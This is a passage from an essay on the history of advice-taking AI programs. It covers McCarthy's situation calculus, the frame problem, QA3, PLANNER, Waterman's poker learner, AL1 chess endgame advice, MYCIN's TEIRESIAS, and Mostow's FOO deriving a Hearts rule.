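After moving to Stanford, McCarthy dealt with the missing time factor in *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (McCarthy, 1963), which presented a formal theory intended for the Advice Taker. Its basic object is the situation, the complete state of affairs at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program holds only particular facts about it. For example, raining(s) means it is raining in situation s. McCarthy calls a property or quantity that varies with the situation a fluent, after Newton's word for a quantity that depends on time.

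*Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* also introduces the operators "cause", "can" and "canult". The sentence cause(π)(s) means that situation s will lead to a later one in which π holds. "Can" covers what is in a person's power in the present situation, and "canult" covers what they can ultimately bring about through a series of actions. McCarthy illustrates the theory with a monkey in a room where bananas hang out of reach. The monkey can push a box under the bananas, climb on it and reach them. McCarthy derives canult(monkey, has(monkey, bananas)) from seven statements about the room and his general axioms.

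This conclusion, that the monkey can get the bananas, is more cautious than the one about the airport. It is not an order to get them, so the existence of a better plan would not make it false. McCarthy explicitly left out how the monkey, or a program, might find the solution.

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, replaced this theory with a fuller one. Researchers now call the approach the situation calculus. It has a term for the situation that results from an action, which one can write as result(a, s). The traveller's position before and after the walk then becomes two sentences that do not conflict:

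at(I, desk, s₀)
at(I, car, result(walk, s₀))

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, of the University of Edinburgh, described their paper as partly an answer to Bar-Hillel's comment that the 1958 paper rested on philosophical presuppositions. They divide intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions and decides what to do. Their paper deals only with the epistemological part. To illustrate the division, they imagine a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person supplies a proof one step at a time, and the program checks it and acts if the proof shows that it should. The program does not search for a plan or proof itself. Bar-Hillel's decisive question concerns the heuristic part, so the paper does not answer it.

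### Reading a plan off a proof

Cordell Green, a doctoral student at Stanford who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, built QA3, a program that searched for its own proofs. He described it in his dissertation, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), where he acknowledged a great debt to McCarthy for the Advice Taker approach. QA3 holds its facts in first-order logic, which adds "for every x" and "there is an x" to propositional logic. It reasons by resolution, a rule of inference J. Alan Robinson published in 1965. Resolution combines modus ponens with substitution for variables, much as McCarthy had expected the Advice Taker's single rule to do. To prove a statement, QA3 assumes that it is false and combines this assumption with the premises until it reaches a contradiction.

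A proof that some plan exists is not much use to a robot unless it also gives the plan. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, shows how QA3 recovers the plan with a small example about pushing an object. Here are his three premises, with "box" for the object:

at(box, b, s₁)
at(box, b, s) → at(box, c, push(box, b, c, s))
at(box, c, s) → at(box, d, push(box, c, d, s))

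One premise is that the box is at b in state s₁. The other two are that pushing it from b puts it at c, and that pushing it from c puts it at d. The expression push(box, b, c, s) names the state that results from the push, so it has the same role as result(a, s).

The question is whether there is a state in which the box is at d. QA3 assumes that there is none, and attaches to this assumption a marker, ANSWER(s), which keeps track of the state it is looking for. The search then runs backwards from the goal:

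1. By the last premise, the box is at d after a push from c, provided that it was at c before. The marker becomes ANSWER(push(box, c, d, s)), and the program now needs a state s with the box at c.
2. By the middle premise, a push from b would produce such a state. The marker becomes ANSWER(push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s))), and the program needs a state with the box at b.
3. The first premise supplies s₁. This contradicts the assumption, and the marker now contains no unknowns.

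The final answer is push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s₁)). Read from the inside out, this means that a robot starts in s₁, pushes the box from b to c, and then pushes it from c to d. McCarthy's airport derivation ended with an order to take one step, whereas QA3 produced the complete plan as a by-product of proving that the goal was reachable.

A valid proof can still produce a plan that nobody can carry out. In another of Green's examples, action i takes a robot from its starting point to either b or c, and the axioms do not say which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which gives the robot no way to choose between j and k. Green fixes this by adding axioms for a test of the robot's location and for a conditional operation, so that the answer becomes a usable program: do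 i, then do j if you are at b, otherwise do k. This works because the robot can find out where it is, whereas a Hearts player has no such test for an opponent's void.

Green tried QA3 on problems that others had written for earlier programs. QA3 answered all 23 of William Cooper's chemistry questions, including four that Cooper's own program had missed. It also solved the monkey problem, in one minute and 14 seconds, and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. On some of the hardest problems it did worse than the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that takes guidance from its user about which subproblem to try next.

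### The frame problem

Adding situations removed the contradiction between the traveller's old and new positions, but it also left the program unable to derive the plan. In the 1958 version, at(car, home) was not tied to a particular time, so it still held after the walk. In the new version, the premises place the car at home only in s₀. To apply the driving rule after the walk, the program must derive that the car is at home in result(walk, s₀), and it cannot, because no premise rules out the car moving during the walk.

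McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem. The obvious remedy is to add a sentence for each thing that each action leaves unchanged, called a frame axiom. The monkey problem is small enough to count them. It has three actions, and four properties are enough to describe the room:

| Action | Monkey's place | Box's place | Monkey on box | Monkey has bananas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the box | changes | changes | same | same |
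| Climb the box | same | same | changes | same |
| Reach for the bananas | same | same | same | changes |

Four of the twelve entries are changes, which the theory has to include anyway. The other eight each need a frame axiom. With 20 actions and 50 properties, if each action changes two properties, there are 40 changes to describe and 960 frame axioms. One can pack several axioms into one long sentence, but somebody still has to work out all 960.

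McCarthy's 1963 statements about the monkey and Green's version for QA3 both include only one of the eight, which is that a box stays where it is when someone climbs it. The plan needs this one because the monkey can reach the bananas only if the box is still under them. It doesn't need the other seven, but McCarthy and Green could tell which one to include only because they already knew the solution. In 1958 McCarthy had ruled out premises that anticipate the problem, and a program that had to solve new problems would need all eight.

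This matters a good deal for taking advice. Suppose an adviser tells the 20-action program about a new property, such as whether the car is locked. Someone then has to say, for each action, whether it locks or unlocks the car. To do so, the adviser would have to know every action in the program, but McCarthy wanted advisers to need little or no knowledge of it.

Frame axioms also slow down the search. Green points out that the program has to prove a condition separately for each state in which it needs it. If a box was red at the start, proving that it is still red after ten actions takes ten steps of inference, even if none of the actions affected its color. He writes that with many conditions to carry forward, the theorem prover will take a long time to find the solution.

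### Why a uniform theorem prover was slow

QA3 uses a uniform procedure, meaning that it applies resolution in the same way to problems about chemistry, monkeys and airports. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a suitable resolution search will eventually find a proof, but there is no limit on how much time and memory it may need.

The transitivity rule from the airport example can quickly multiply a program's goals. To prove that the traveller is in the county, the program can replace that goal with two others, that the traveller is at some place y and that y is in the county. Applying the rule to both gives four goals, and ten rounds give 1,024. Each application is logically correct, but most of the goals are pointless because the answer is only two steps away. The rule describes how places are related but does not include the advice that it is worth using to look for an area that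 contains both ends of a journey, and seldom otherwise.

Green blames much of QA3's slowness on his computer, where a single function call took about 1.5 milliseconds, and he was moving the program to a faster machine. That would have helped with easy questions, but speed helps very little when the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. If every step offers ten choices, a machine a hundred times faster can search only two steps further in the same time.

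Green acknowledged the limits that a faster machine would not remove. QA3 decided which stored facts were relevant mainly by checking whether they would combine with the statement it was working on. He found this adequate for easy problems, but wrote that the program "becomes inundated" when it has too many possibly relevant facts. Bar-Hillel had predicted this difficulty, and it appeared long before anyone had stored millions of facts. One medical experiment that Green described as a success used 300 clauses, the simple statements into which QA3 broke up its facts.

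Good results also depended on how the facts were written. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Green reports that several people wrote axioms for it, and that many versions did not lead to a solution. With a well-chosen set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily. It generated 98 clauses, kept 25, and used 13 of those in the proof. The versions that failed could be just as true, but they did not suit the way the program searched.

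To help QA3 recognise a cube in a line drawing, Green added a condition that kept it from treating two corners as one, and replaced its usual search strategy with one that scored each partial solution by how much of the cube it contained. The program then made no wrong turns. Green presents the example to illustrate how one can "tune" the theorem prover to a problem. It also shows how far QA3 was from the Advice Taker. An adviser could add a fact by typing a sentence, but improving how the program used its facts usually required someone who understood the search, and changing the strategy radically meant editing the program in LISP. McCarthy had wanted to write heuristics in the same language as facts to avoid this.

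### PLANNER

Carl Hewitt, a doctoral student at MIT, designed PLANNER, a programming language that let programmers specify how a fact should be used. He presented it in 1969, at the same conference as Green's paper. In logic, A → B is a statement, and the theorem prover determines how it is used. In PLANNER, the programmer turns it into one of two kinds of procedure. The first runs when the program's goal is to establish B, and tries to establish A. The second runs when A is added to the program's records, and adds B as well.

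A goal in a PLANNER procedure can carry a recommendation about which other procedures to try, and in what order. Here is how the airport's driving rule might look, in plain words instead of PLANNER's own notation:

DRIVE: to establish at(I, q)
- find a drivable area that contains q and the car
- establish at(I, car), using WALK and nothing else
- erase my old location and record at(I, q)

The recommendation is "using WALK and nothing else". Without it, the program could try to reach the car by applying DRIVE again, with the car as the destination. It would then need to be at the car to drive to the car, and could repeat this loop indefinitely. The logical version of the rule has no place for such a recommendation. If a step in the procedure fails, PLANNER goes back to the last choice it made, undoes what it has done since, and tries the next option.

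The last line of DRIVE also avoids most of the frame problem. The program keeps one set of records for the present situation, and an action changes only the records named in its procedure. If the procedure doesn't mention the car's colour, the record of it stays in place without any axiom or inference. However, the programmer must list every effect of the action, including indirect ones. Driving the car also moves the suitcase in the boot, but the version above would still record the suitcase as being at home.

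A smaller version of the language, Micro-Planner, became widely known through Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which took instructions in English about moving toy blocks. SHRDLU could accept some new facts in conversation, but programmers had to write most of PLANNER's recommendations. If an adviser tells the travel program about bicycles, DRIVE will not use a new CYCLE procedure to reach the car until someone edits the line that allows only WALK. A programmer could avoid this edit by describing the permitted procedures instead of naming them, but would have to foresee what kinds of procedure might be added later.

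Turning a fact into a procedure also limits its uses. If "A implies B" is written as a rule that runs when the program has the goal B, the rule will not run when the program receives A as a new fact, so the programmer may have to write the same fact twice. McCarthy had listed such limits in 1958 as reasons for preferring declarative sentences. PLANNER had these limits, but in return it gave programmers control over the search.

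Many researchers came to think the exchange was worth making. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes the field's shift from a power-based strategy to a knowledge-based one. It quotes Minsky and Papert (1974), who count the search for better resolution methods as part of the "Power strategy". In the newer view, a problem solver must know explicitly how to use its knowledge, and needs practical knowledge of the subject as well as general techniques.

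### McCarthy's later assessments

McCarthy's group returned to the Advice Taker more than twenty years after Teddington. Lewis Creary's *Design of the New Problem Solver as of 31 March, 1980* (1980) sets out the Stanford Formal Reasoning Group's plan for an advice-taking program. Creary writes that a preliminary review had found the basic design of the Advice Taker sound and the prospects for building it good. The group would start with a program that planned journeys, including the telephone calls and letters they required, and would add advice-taking later. The document is an interim report, and several of its sections are still notes.

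The plan changes the 1958 proposal in two important ways. McCarthy had wanted advisers who knew little about the program. Creary replies that such advisers are unlikely to guess what it needs to be told. He therefore proposes that the adviser first say what ought to improve. The program would then work out what knowledge it lacked, ask for it, and say what form of answer would be easiest to use. To do this, it would need to know which kinds of knowledge each kind of task requires.

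Creary also doubts that facts are always the best advice. Sometimes a program most needs a rule of thumb about what to do, which an expert would naturally state as a conditional instruction. Ideally, he thinks, the program would accept advice in whatever form suited the adviser and convert it into the form it could use most efficiently. He suggests that a program might either interpret general knowledge each time it acts or compile it into special-purpose procedures. If it can do neither with a certain kind of knowledge, he argues, it cannot take that kind of knowledge as advice. Mostow's work on operationalization, then under way at Carnegie Mellon, focused on the same difficulty of making advice executable.

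Creary reports that trying to solve the frame problem by writing down everything an action leaves unchanged had led to "excessive numbers of excessively complicated axioms". Researchers were moving towards default reasoning, in which a program assumes that things stay as they are unless it has reason to think otherwise. McCarthy's version was circumscription, a method for concluding that the only exceptions to a rule are those that the known facts require. Unlike in ordinary logic, the program can withdraw such a conclusion when it learns something new. If an adviser mentioned a flat tyre, the program would stop assuming that it could drive, and nobody would have to find and rewrite the driving rule.

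The flat tyre is an instance of what McCarthy and Hayes called the qualification problem. Almost any rule about the effects of an action has more exceptions than anyone can list. Creary's example is looking up a number in a telephone book, which fails if the number is illegible, the page is missing or the lights go out. He considers it hopeless to write all the exceptions into the rule, and wants rules that hold "under normal conditions". Bar-Hillel had said in 1958 that the airport plan depended on thousands of other things. The group now treated that as a problem with the form of the rules, rather than a lack of detail in a model that was already right.

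McCarthy gave his own assessment in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the belated written version of his 1971 Turing Award lecture. He still favored declarative sentences. Someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain a noise they have heard. A procedure for making noises would serve only the first purpose.

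McCarthy was much less satisfied with what the field had achieved. A small addition to the idea behind a program still often meant rewriting the program completely, starting with its data structures. The Advice Taker was supposed to solve this problem. Nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. McCarthy thought the key was a language for expressing such knowledge, so he still regarded the epistemological part as unfinished. He also conceded that a critic can say of any axiom that it holds only in a certain context. Bar-Hillel's remark about the taxi was a criticism of this kind. McCarthy suggested making contexts objects in the logic, so that a program could reason about where a sentence applied.

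## Poker, chess and medical programs whose advisers did the translating

McCarthy wanted one language for every subject. From the late 1960s, other researchers built programs that took advice about a single subject, in a vocabulary that a programmer had fixed beforehand. Every term stood for something the program could look up, calculate or do, so the program could act immediately on advice that used only those terms. But the adviser had to translate the advice into them first.

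### Poker advice as an ordered list of rules

Waterman's *Machine Learning of Heuristics* (1968) describes a program that decides how to bet in two-player draw poker. Each player gets five cards and may replace up to three of them, with a round of betting before and after. A player can bet, call (match the opponent's last bet, which ends the round) or drop (give up the pot).

Donald Waterman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, kept the heuristics in his poker program separate from the rest of the code so that the program could find and change them one at a time. Seven quantities described the state of the game: the player's hand, the pot, the last bet, the ratio of the pot to the last bet, the number of cards the opponent replaced, how easily the opponent could be bluffed, and how conservatively the opponent played.

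One of his heuristics is that a player with an excellent chance of winning should bet as much as possible without making the opponent drop, but should call once the pot is quite large. Waterman rewrote this in a formal language:

if H = EC then (if P > K₁ and B ≠ 0 then CALL else BETLAP)

H is the hand, EC is the class of hands with an excellent chance, P is the pot and B is the last bet. BETLAP stands for the largest bet that the opponent is likely to stay in for. The statement then becomes two rules, given here with their right-hand sides in words:

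(EC, P1, B5, *, *, *, *) → call
(EC, *, *, *, *, *, *) → make the largest bet the opponent is likely to stay in for

Each rule has a place for each of the seven quantities, and an asterisk means the quantity doesn't matter. Separate lines define P1 as a pot greater than K₁ and B5 as a last bet greater than zero. The program goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits, so it makes the large bet only when the rule for calling doesn't fit.

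The translation replaced "quite large" with a number, K₁, and added the condition B ≠ 0 from the rules of poker, which don't let a player call before anyone has bet. Finally, Waterman translated the formal language into the program's rules by hand. He considered the step from English to the formal language quite easy, provided that somebody had already chosen and defined the quantities.

That proviso covers much of the work. Whether a hand has an excellent chance of winning depends on the opponent's cards, which the program cannot see. Waterman therefore gave it a formula for estimating the value of the opponent's hand, in which a and b are constants:

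expected hand = a − b × average bet × number of opponent's bets × likelihood of bluffing

The likelihood of bluffing rises when the program catches the opponent bluffing and falls when the opponent plays conservatively. It is a score rather than a true probability, so it can be negative. When it is, heavy betting raises the estimate. Waterman's formula replaced a condition about hidden cards with one about bets that every player could see. The void-suit advice in Hearts needs the same kind of replacement.

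### Correcting the program during play

A human trainer could also build up the list from almost nothing. The program started with a single rule, which made a random decision in every situation. It had the formulas for its estimates but no definitions of terms such as "large". It played against a human opponent and, after choosing each move, asked the trainer whether the choice was acceptable. If it wasn't, the trainer gave a better decision, named the quantities that mattered to that decision, and classified each one, for example by saying that the pot was small.

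Suppose the program has a hand in its weakest class, the opponent has just bet 12, and the random rule produces a large bet. The trainer says the program should drop, because the hand is in the weakest class and the last bet is large. The program has no definition of a large bet, so it defines one as more than 11. It then writes a rule to drop when it has such a hand and the last bet is large, and inserts it directly above the random rule. The new rule would have no effect below the random rule, which fits every situation.

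Later the opponent bets 10 on a similar hand, and the program again makes a random decision. The trainer gives the same correction. This time the program can extend its definition of a large bet to "more than 9" instead of adding a new rule. Waterman limited how far a single correction could stretch a definition, since stretching it too far could make the training unstable and fill the list with redundant rules.

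If a more specific rule causes the mistake, the program looks above it for a rule that leads to the recommended decision and that it can widen to fit the situation. If it finds none, it looks below. To use a lower rule, it must also narrow the faulty rule and any others that would apply first. If neither method works, it inserts a new rule immediately above the faulty one.

The trainer therefore didn't need to know which rules the program already had or where a correction belonged, which satisfied part of McCarthy's test. But the trainer had to explain every correction in terms of the seven quantities.

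Under one rule from this training, the program bluffs by betting between 10 and 15 if its hand is in the second-weakest of four classes, the pot is small, the opponent has not yet bet, and the opponent seems possible to bluff.

### How the trained program compared with a human player

Waterman tested each version of the program in five games of five hands against the same experienced human player. At least a day later, the two played the same hands again with the cards exchanged and the games in a different order. Waterman could then compare what each won with the same cards, which removed much of the luck of the deal.

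| Source of the rules | Corrections | Betting rules | Program's winnings compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | none | 1 | 71% less |
| Written by hand | none | 28 | 5% more |
| Human trainer | 38 | 26 | 6.8% less |
| Program as trainer | 29 | 19 | about the same |
| Deduction from axioms | 57 | 14 | slightly less |

The 5% figure comes from Panitzek and Schweizer, in *Knowledge Engineering in Spielen*, a German summary of Waterman's later article on the program.

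Waterman concluded that the program played at roughly the level of an experienced human. His evidence was 25 deals against one opponent, each played from both sides, so the differences of a few percentage points between the better versions mean little. The program began by betting at random, and its improvement from 71% to 6.8% after fewer than forty corrections is much harder to attribute to chance.

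When the trainer was a program, it judged the learner's decisions by the hand-written rules, so Waterman could measure how much of the trainer's knowledge the learner had acquired. In 50 consecutive situations after training, the two programs agreed almost every time, although the learner had nine fewer rules. He used a program for this measurement because a human might judge the same decision differently on another day. He suggested that such inconsistency explained why five of the 31 rules created under the human trainer became redundant, compared with one of 20 under the program.

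In the last version, the program worked out its own corrections. Waterman gave it the rules of poker and some general statements about the game, written in logic. After a hand in which both players showed their cards, the program used the opponent's cards to deduce what it should have bet. It learned nothing from hands in which someone folded, because the opponent's cards stayed hidden.

After training, the program's decisions matched these deductions only 82% of the time. Waterman's explanation was that the deductions used information unavailable during play. Two situations could look identical to the program as it played but require different decisions because the opponent's hidden cards differed. The program's corrections then contradicted each other, and no rule based on the seven quantities could satisfy both.

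### Patterns with weights in chess

Albert Zobrist and Fredric Carlson, of the University of Southern California, wrote a chess program that took advice. *Scientific American* presented their article, *An Advice-Taking Chess Computer* (Zobrist, 1973), as describing the first machine "able to take lessons from a master". The master was Charles Kalme, also of the university. The SIGART Newsletter (1973) gives his rating as 2,455.

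The advice consisted of patterns of pieces on the board, each with a weight. For example, an adviser might describe a rook on a file with no pawns and give the pattern a small positive weight. A program can look for such patterns in the position after each possible move and add their weights to its assessment of the move.

In Samuel's checkers program, only a programmer could add a feature. A pattern is data, so an adviser can add one without changing the code that looks for patterns. However, the effect of a weight depends on the other weights. If the adviser gives the rook pattern a weight of 5, the program may sacrifice a pawn to achieve the pattern or may ignore it, depending on what a pawn is worth. The adviser therefore has to know something about the advice already in the program to choose a sensible weight.

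Chess for All Ages' *An 'Advice-taking' Chess Machine* (2023) reproduces a magazine advertisement for the article. The advertisement printed a game between Kalme and an IBM 370/155 computer and asked readers whether they could tell which had White, but it gave no measure of how much the lessons helped. A single game chosen for an advertisement is poor evidence of how well the program usually played.

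### Endgame advice as goals

Donald Michie, of the University of Edinburgh, and Ivan Bratko used goals instead of weights in Advice Language 1 (AL1), which they applied to chess endgames. The adviser states a goal and a condition to maintain until it is reached, and can also restrict which moves the program considers. The program then searches for moves that meet these requirements. The adviser lists several pieces of advice in order of preference, and the program follows the first one for which it finds such moves.

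In the ending of king and rook against king, White can force checkmate, but only by using both pieces to drive the black king to the edge of the board. Players find the method easy to describe, but it is hard to program directly. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, cites an earlier programmer, Zuidema, who reported great difficulty writing a correct program for it.

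Here is how advice for this ending might look in plain words:

1. Checkmate within two moves, without losing the rook.
2. Reduce the area open to the black king, without losing the rook.
3. Bring the white king closer to the black king, without losing the rook or enlarging that area.

Suppose White has a king on e4 and a rook on e5, Black has a king on g6, and it is White's move. The rook controls the fifth rank and the e-file above it, which confines the black king to the nine-square block from f6 to h8. There is no checkmate within two moves, so the program turns to the second piece of advice.

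Moving the rook to g5 would give check, but the black king could capture it, which breaks the condition. On f5 the rook is also next to the black king, but the white king defends it. This move confines the black king to the six squares from g6 to h8. The king can move to g7, h7 or h6, but none of these moves wins the rook or gets the king out of the smaller area, so the search accepts the rook's move.

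It has found a very short forcing tree. The tree contains one move at each of White's turns and every legal reply at each of Black's, and every branch ends with the goal achieved. Niblett traces the idea to an earlier endgame program by Barbara Huberman. AL1 adopted her approach but controlled the search more flexibly.

The adviser never mentioned f5, or even said which piece to move. AL1 came closer than Waterman's rules to what McCarthy wanted, because the adviser described a desirable situation and the program found the action. But somebody still had to write a test for whether the rook is safe and a calculation of the area open to the king. In chess this is always possible in principle, because the whole position is visible. The goals resemble what a chess teacher might say to a student. A later prototype tutor, *UMRAO*, used an extension of the language to represent the plans of expert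 and novice players.

AL1 did well in a much harder ending, in which a king and knight try to hold out against a king and rook. Bratko reports in *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* that an advice program based on comparatively simple concepts performed about as well as a human chess master.

Niblett applied a stricter standard, calling a strategy correct only if it always achieved at least the result that perfect play would guarantee. He built a table of this ending to check the advice. Bratko's advice contained errors, and so did the second version, which he wrote after errors appeared in the first version's play. These errors are consistent with the comparison with a master, because Niblett found, contrary to his expectations, that correct play in this ending is hard even for masters.

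His more damaging conclusion is that any attempt to make the advice for this ending fully correct produces a system that is hard to understand and hard to modify a little at a time. Two of the main reasons for using advice were to make systems easy to understand and modify. However, he could prove that Bratko's strategy for king and rook against king was correct, and the method worked best in endings like that one, where a few goals were enough.

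### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to a rule

A poker trainer could correct a bad bet as soon as the program chose it. When a program chains many rules together to reach a conclusion, an expert may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which rule caused the error. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had this problem. It asked a doctor about a patient with an infection, tried to identify the organism causing it, and recommended treatment.

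One of MYCIN's best-known rules concerns bacteroides, a group of bacteria that live in the gut. If the patient has a primary bacteremia (a blood infection with no other obvious source), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract, there is suggestive evidence that the organism is bacteroides. The strength of this evidence is 0.7, where 1 means certainty. To use the rule, MYCIN works backwards from the question of what the organism is, trying to establish each condition by asking the doctor or applying other rules.

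Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to help an expert physician correct and extend these rules. He named it after the blind prophet in *Oedipus the King* because it had "higher-order" knowledge, meaning knowledge about what MYCIN knew. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes the expert's exchanges with TEIRESIAS as a high-level dialogue in a restricted subset of natural language.

The dialogue begins with explanation. In the journal version, *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), Davis calls this a prerequisite for adding knowledge, because the expert must first discover what the program already knows. In the example from *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter of his book on TEIRESIAS, an expert notices that MYCIN has misidentified organisms. The expert first uses the explanations to track down the problem alone. Davis then repeats the case to show how TEIRESIAS can direct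 the search, and continues until the expert has added a new rule.

To trace an error, the expert asks how MYCIN reached a conclusion. TEIRESIAS shows the rule it used and the conditions that were satisfied. If one of those conditions looks wrong, the expert can ask how MYCIN established it, and work back to a faulty or missing rule. The expert then types a new rule in English, and TEIRESIAS translates it and displays its interpretation so that the expert can correct it. TEIRESIAS can also compare the new rule with existing ones and suggest a missing condition. For example, if most rules that identify an organism by the same kind of evidence also mention the site of the culture, and the new rule doesn't, it can suggest adding the site.

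TEIRESIAS partly met Creary's objection that advisers were unlikely to guess what a program needed to be told, because it gave the expert a way to find out. Davis's evidence is a worked example, which shows that such a correction is possible but doesn't measure how often physicians could make one unaided or how much their corrections improved MYCIN's diagnoses.

### What the adviser had to know

The MYCIN researchers shared McCarthy's aim of adding knowledge without reprogramming. A poker trainer or a physician could change how a program behaved without reading its code, but they had to know its vocabulary, which was more than McCarthy had hoped advisers would need to know about the program. A physician adding a rule to MYCIN had to use terms it recognised and include a number for the strength of the evidence, which doctors do not normally give when talking to a colleague.

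Learning a vocabulary takes little effort relative to its use if the adviser has a lot to say in it. Once Waterman had defined his seven quantities, the trainer could make each correction in a few words. Much more work is needed when the adviser notices something the vocabulary doesn't cover. If a poker opponent always hesitates before bluffing, the trainer cannot tell the program, because none of the seven quantities depends on time. A programmer would have to add another quantity and a way to measure it.

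The void-suit advice would have the same problem. In Waterman's format it would be a short rule: if an opponent is probably void in a suit, don't lead that suit. Almost all the difficulty lies in estimating that probability. In these programs a person had to devise such estimates, but Mostow wanted a program to do that too.

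## How FOO turned "avoid taking points" into a rule for playing low

In 1979, Mostow and Hayes-Roth described methods a machine could use to make advice operational. Mostow was still building his program FOO, which became the subject of his 1981 doctoral thesis. FOO took Hearts advice that a person had already coded in a LISP-like notation and rewrote it step by step until it mentioned only things a player could observe or do. It turned "avoid taking points" into a rule to play a low card when following suit in a trick that might contain points.

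*Explanation-Based Learning*, a survey of related programs by Ellman (1987), reports that FOO relied on its user to choose the sequence of rules it applied, and that some sequences ran to more than 100 rule applications. Mostow and Hayes-Roth called the general approach "machine-aided heuristic programming", which is a fair description. Mostow tested his programs mainly on Hearts, but also ran some tests in music composition.

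### What went into the program

FOO needed three things: the coded advice, definitions of the terms used in it, and rules for rewriting expressions. The advice in this example was:

(avoid (take-points me) (trick))

In words, this means "avoid an event in which I take points during the current trick". "Avoid taking points" is advice for a whole game of Hearts, but the person who coded it had already limited it to one trick, a decision the English leaves open. A beginner following the English advice might keep low cards for later, or throw away the queen of spades at the first safe chance. Neither would follow from the coded version, because it covers only the current trick.

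The definitions supplied the program's knowledge of Hearts. Ellman reproduces four of them from Mostow's work:

| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| avoid | (lambda (e s) (achieve (not (during s e)))) | To avoid event e in situation s, bring it about that e does not happen during s. |
| trick | (lambda (scenario (each p (players) (play-card p)) (take-trick (trick-winner)))) | In a trick, each player plays a card, and then the winner takes the trick. |
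| point-cards | (lambda (set-of c (cards) (has-points c))) | The point cards are all the cards that carry points. |
| void | (lambda (p suit) (not (exists c (cards-in-hand p) (in-suit c suit)))) | Player p is void in a suit if p's hand contains no card of that suit. |

In a definition, "lambda" introduces the blanks to be filled. The definition of "avoid" has two blanks, e and s, and the definition of "trick" has none.

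The transformation rules, by contrast, were not specific to Hearts. The most basic one, unfolding, replaced a term with its definition and filled in the definition's blanks with whatever the term applied to. Other rules split an event into cases, compared two events, simplified logical expressions, or replaced a condition with one that was easier to check. Mostow could therefore use the same rules for music by giving the program different definitions.

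Mostow and Hayes-Roth describe the notation as typed, meaning that every expression belongs to a kind, such as a card, a player or an event. They also call it applicative, meaning that expressions consist of functions applied to arguments and no command changes the machine's memory. A rule can therefore replace part of an expression with an equivalent part without checking what has happened elsewhere in the program. The meaning of each part did not depend on when the machine reached it, which was one of the advantages McCarthy saw in declarative sentences.

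### From the advice to "do not win a trick that has points"

Ellman takes his account of the derivation from a 1982 handbook by Paul Cohen and Edward Feigenbaum. *Example Learning System* gives more of the intermediate formulas. Both contain misprints. For example, Ellman's version of one formula equates the winner of the trick with the statement that the trick has points, and the Cardiff notes print a ≥ sign where the last formula needs an implication. The formulas below correct these errors, rename some variables and reverse the order of two conditions in the final rule.

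The derivation begins by unfolding "avoid". The event e is (take-points me) and the situation s is (trick), so the advice becomes:

(achieve (not (during (trick) (take-points me))))

This means "bring it about that I do not take points during the trick". It is equivalent to the coded advice, because the program has only replaced a word with its definition. Unfolding "trick" in the same way gives:

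(achieve (not (during (scenario (each p (players) (play-card p)) (take-trick (trick-winner))) (take-points me))))

The formula now means "bring it about that I do not take points while each player plays a card and the winner then takes the trick", which is again equivalent to the previous version. Because the formula now includes the two events that make up a trick, the program can examine them separately, though the player is no closer to choosing a card.

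That is the purpose of the next step, case analysis. If I take points during the trick, I must do so either while the players are putting down their cards or while the winner is picking them up. Written out in full, the split gives:

(achieve (not (or (during (each p (players) (play-card p)) (take-points me)) (during (take-trick (trick-winner)) (take-points me)))))

FOO discards the first case, because nobody takes points by putting a card on the table. Ellman lists an "intersection search" among the methods used in the derivation, and this is a natural place for one. Such a search would follow the definitions of "play-card" and "take-points" to see whether any event belongs to both. Here none does, which leaves:

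(achieve (not (during (take-trick (trick-winner)) (take-points me))))

In words, the advice becomes "bring it about that I do not take points when the winner takes the trick". This step preserves the meaning under the rules of Hearts, but it depends on the definitions being complete. Suppose players add a house rule that anyone who wrongly fails to follow suit immediately gets five penalty points. A player could then take points while playing a card, but FOO would still eliminate that case if nobody had added the house rule to the definitions.

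Next the program unfolds "take-points". Taking points means taking some point card, and taking a trick means taking each of the cards played to it, so the formula becomes:

(achieve (not (exists x (cards-played) (exists y (point-cards) (during (take (trick-winner) x) (take me y))))))

Here x stands for a card played to the trick and y for a point card. The formula means "ensure that there is no played card x and point card y such that I take y while the winner is taking x". This is awkward but equivalent to the previous version, and it is useful because it contains two events of the same kind, (take (trick-winner) x) and (take me y). The program now has to determine when one happens during the other.

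It does so by partial matching. The two events would be identical if their parts were identical, so the program compares them and turns each difference into a condition. The first parts match if the winner of the trick is me, and the second parts match if x and y are the same card. Replacing the "during" expression with these two conditions gives:

(achieve (not (exists x (cards-played) (exists y (point-cards) (and (= (trick-winner) me) (= x y))))))

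This means "bring it about that there is no card that is both a played card and a point card while I am the winner". *Example Learning System* rightly calls the match a hypothesis. If the winner is me and the cards are the same, I certainly take a point card. The reverse holds only if winning a trick is my one way to take cards from it. That is true in Hearts, so the step preserves the meaning there. In a partnership game where I also received every card my partner won, I could take points from a trick my partner won, and the match would miss that case.

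The rest of this stage is simplification. A card that is both a played card and a point card exists exactly when the trick has points, and the condition about the winner is the same whichever card it is. The result is:

(achieve (not (and (trick-has-points) (= (trick-winner) me))))

In plain English, the result is "do not win a trick that has points". Any Hearts player could have said this, but the program needed many steps to reach it. It had no rule that connected points with winning, so it derived the connection by combining the definition of a trick with what it means to take a card.

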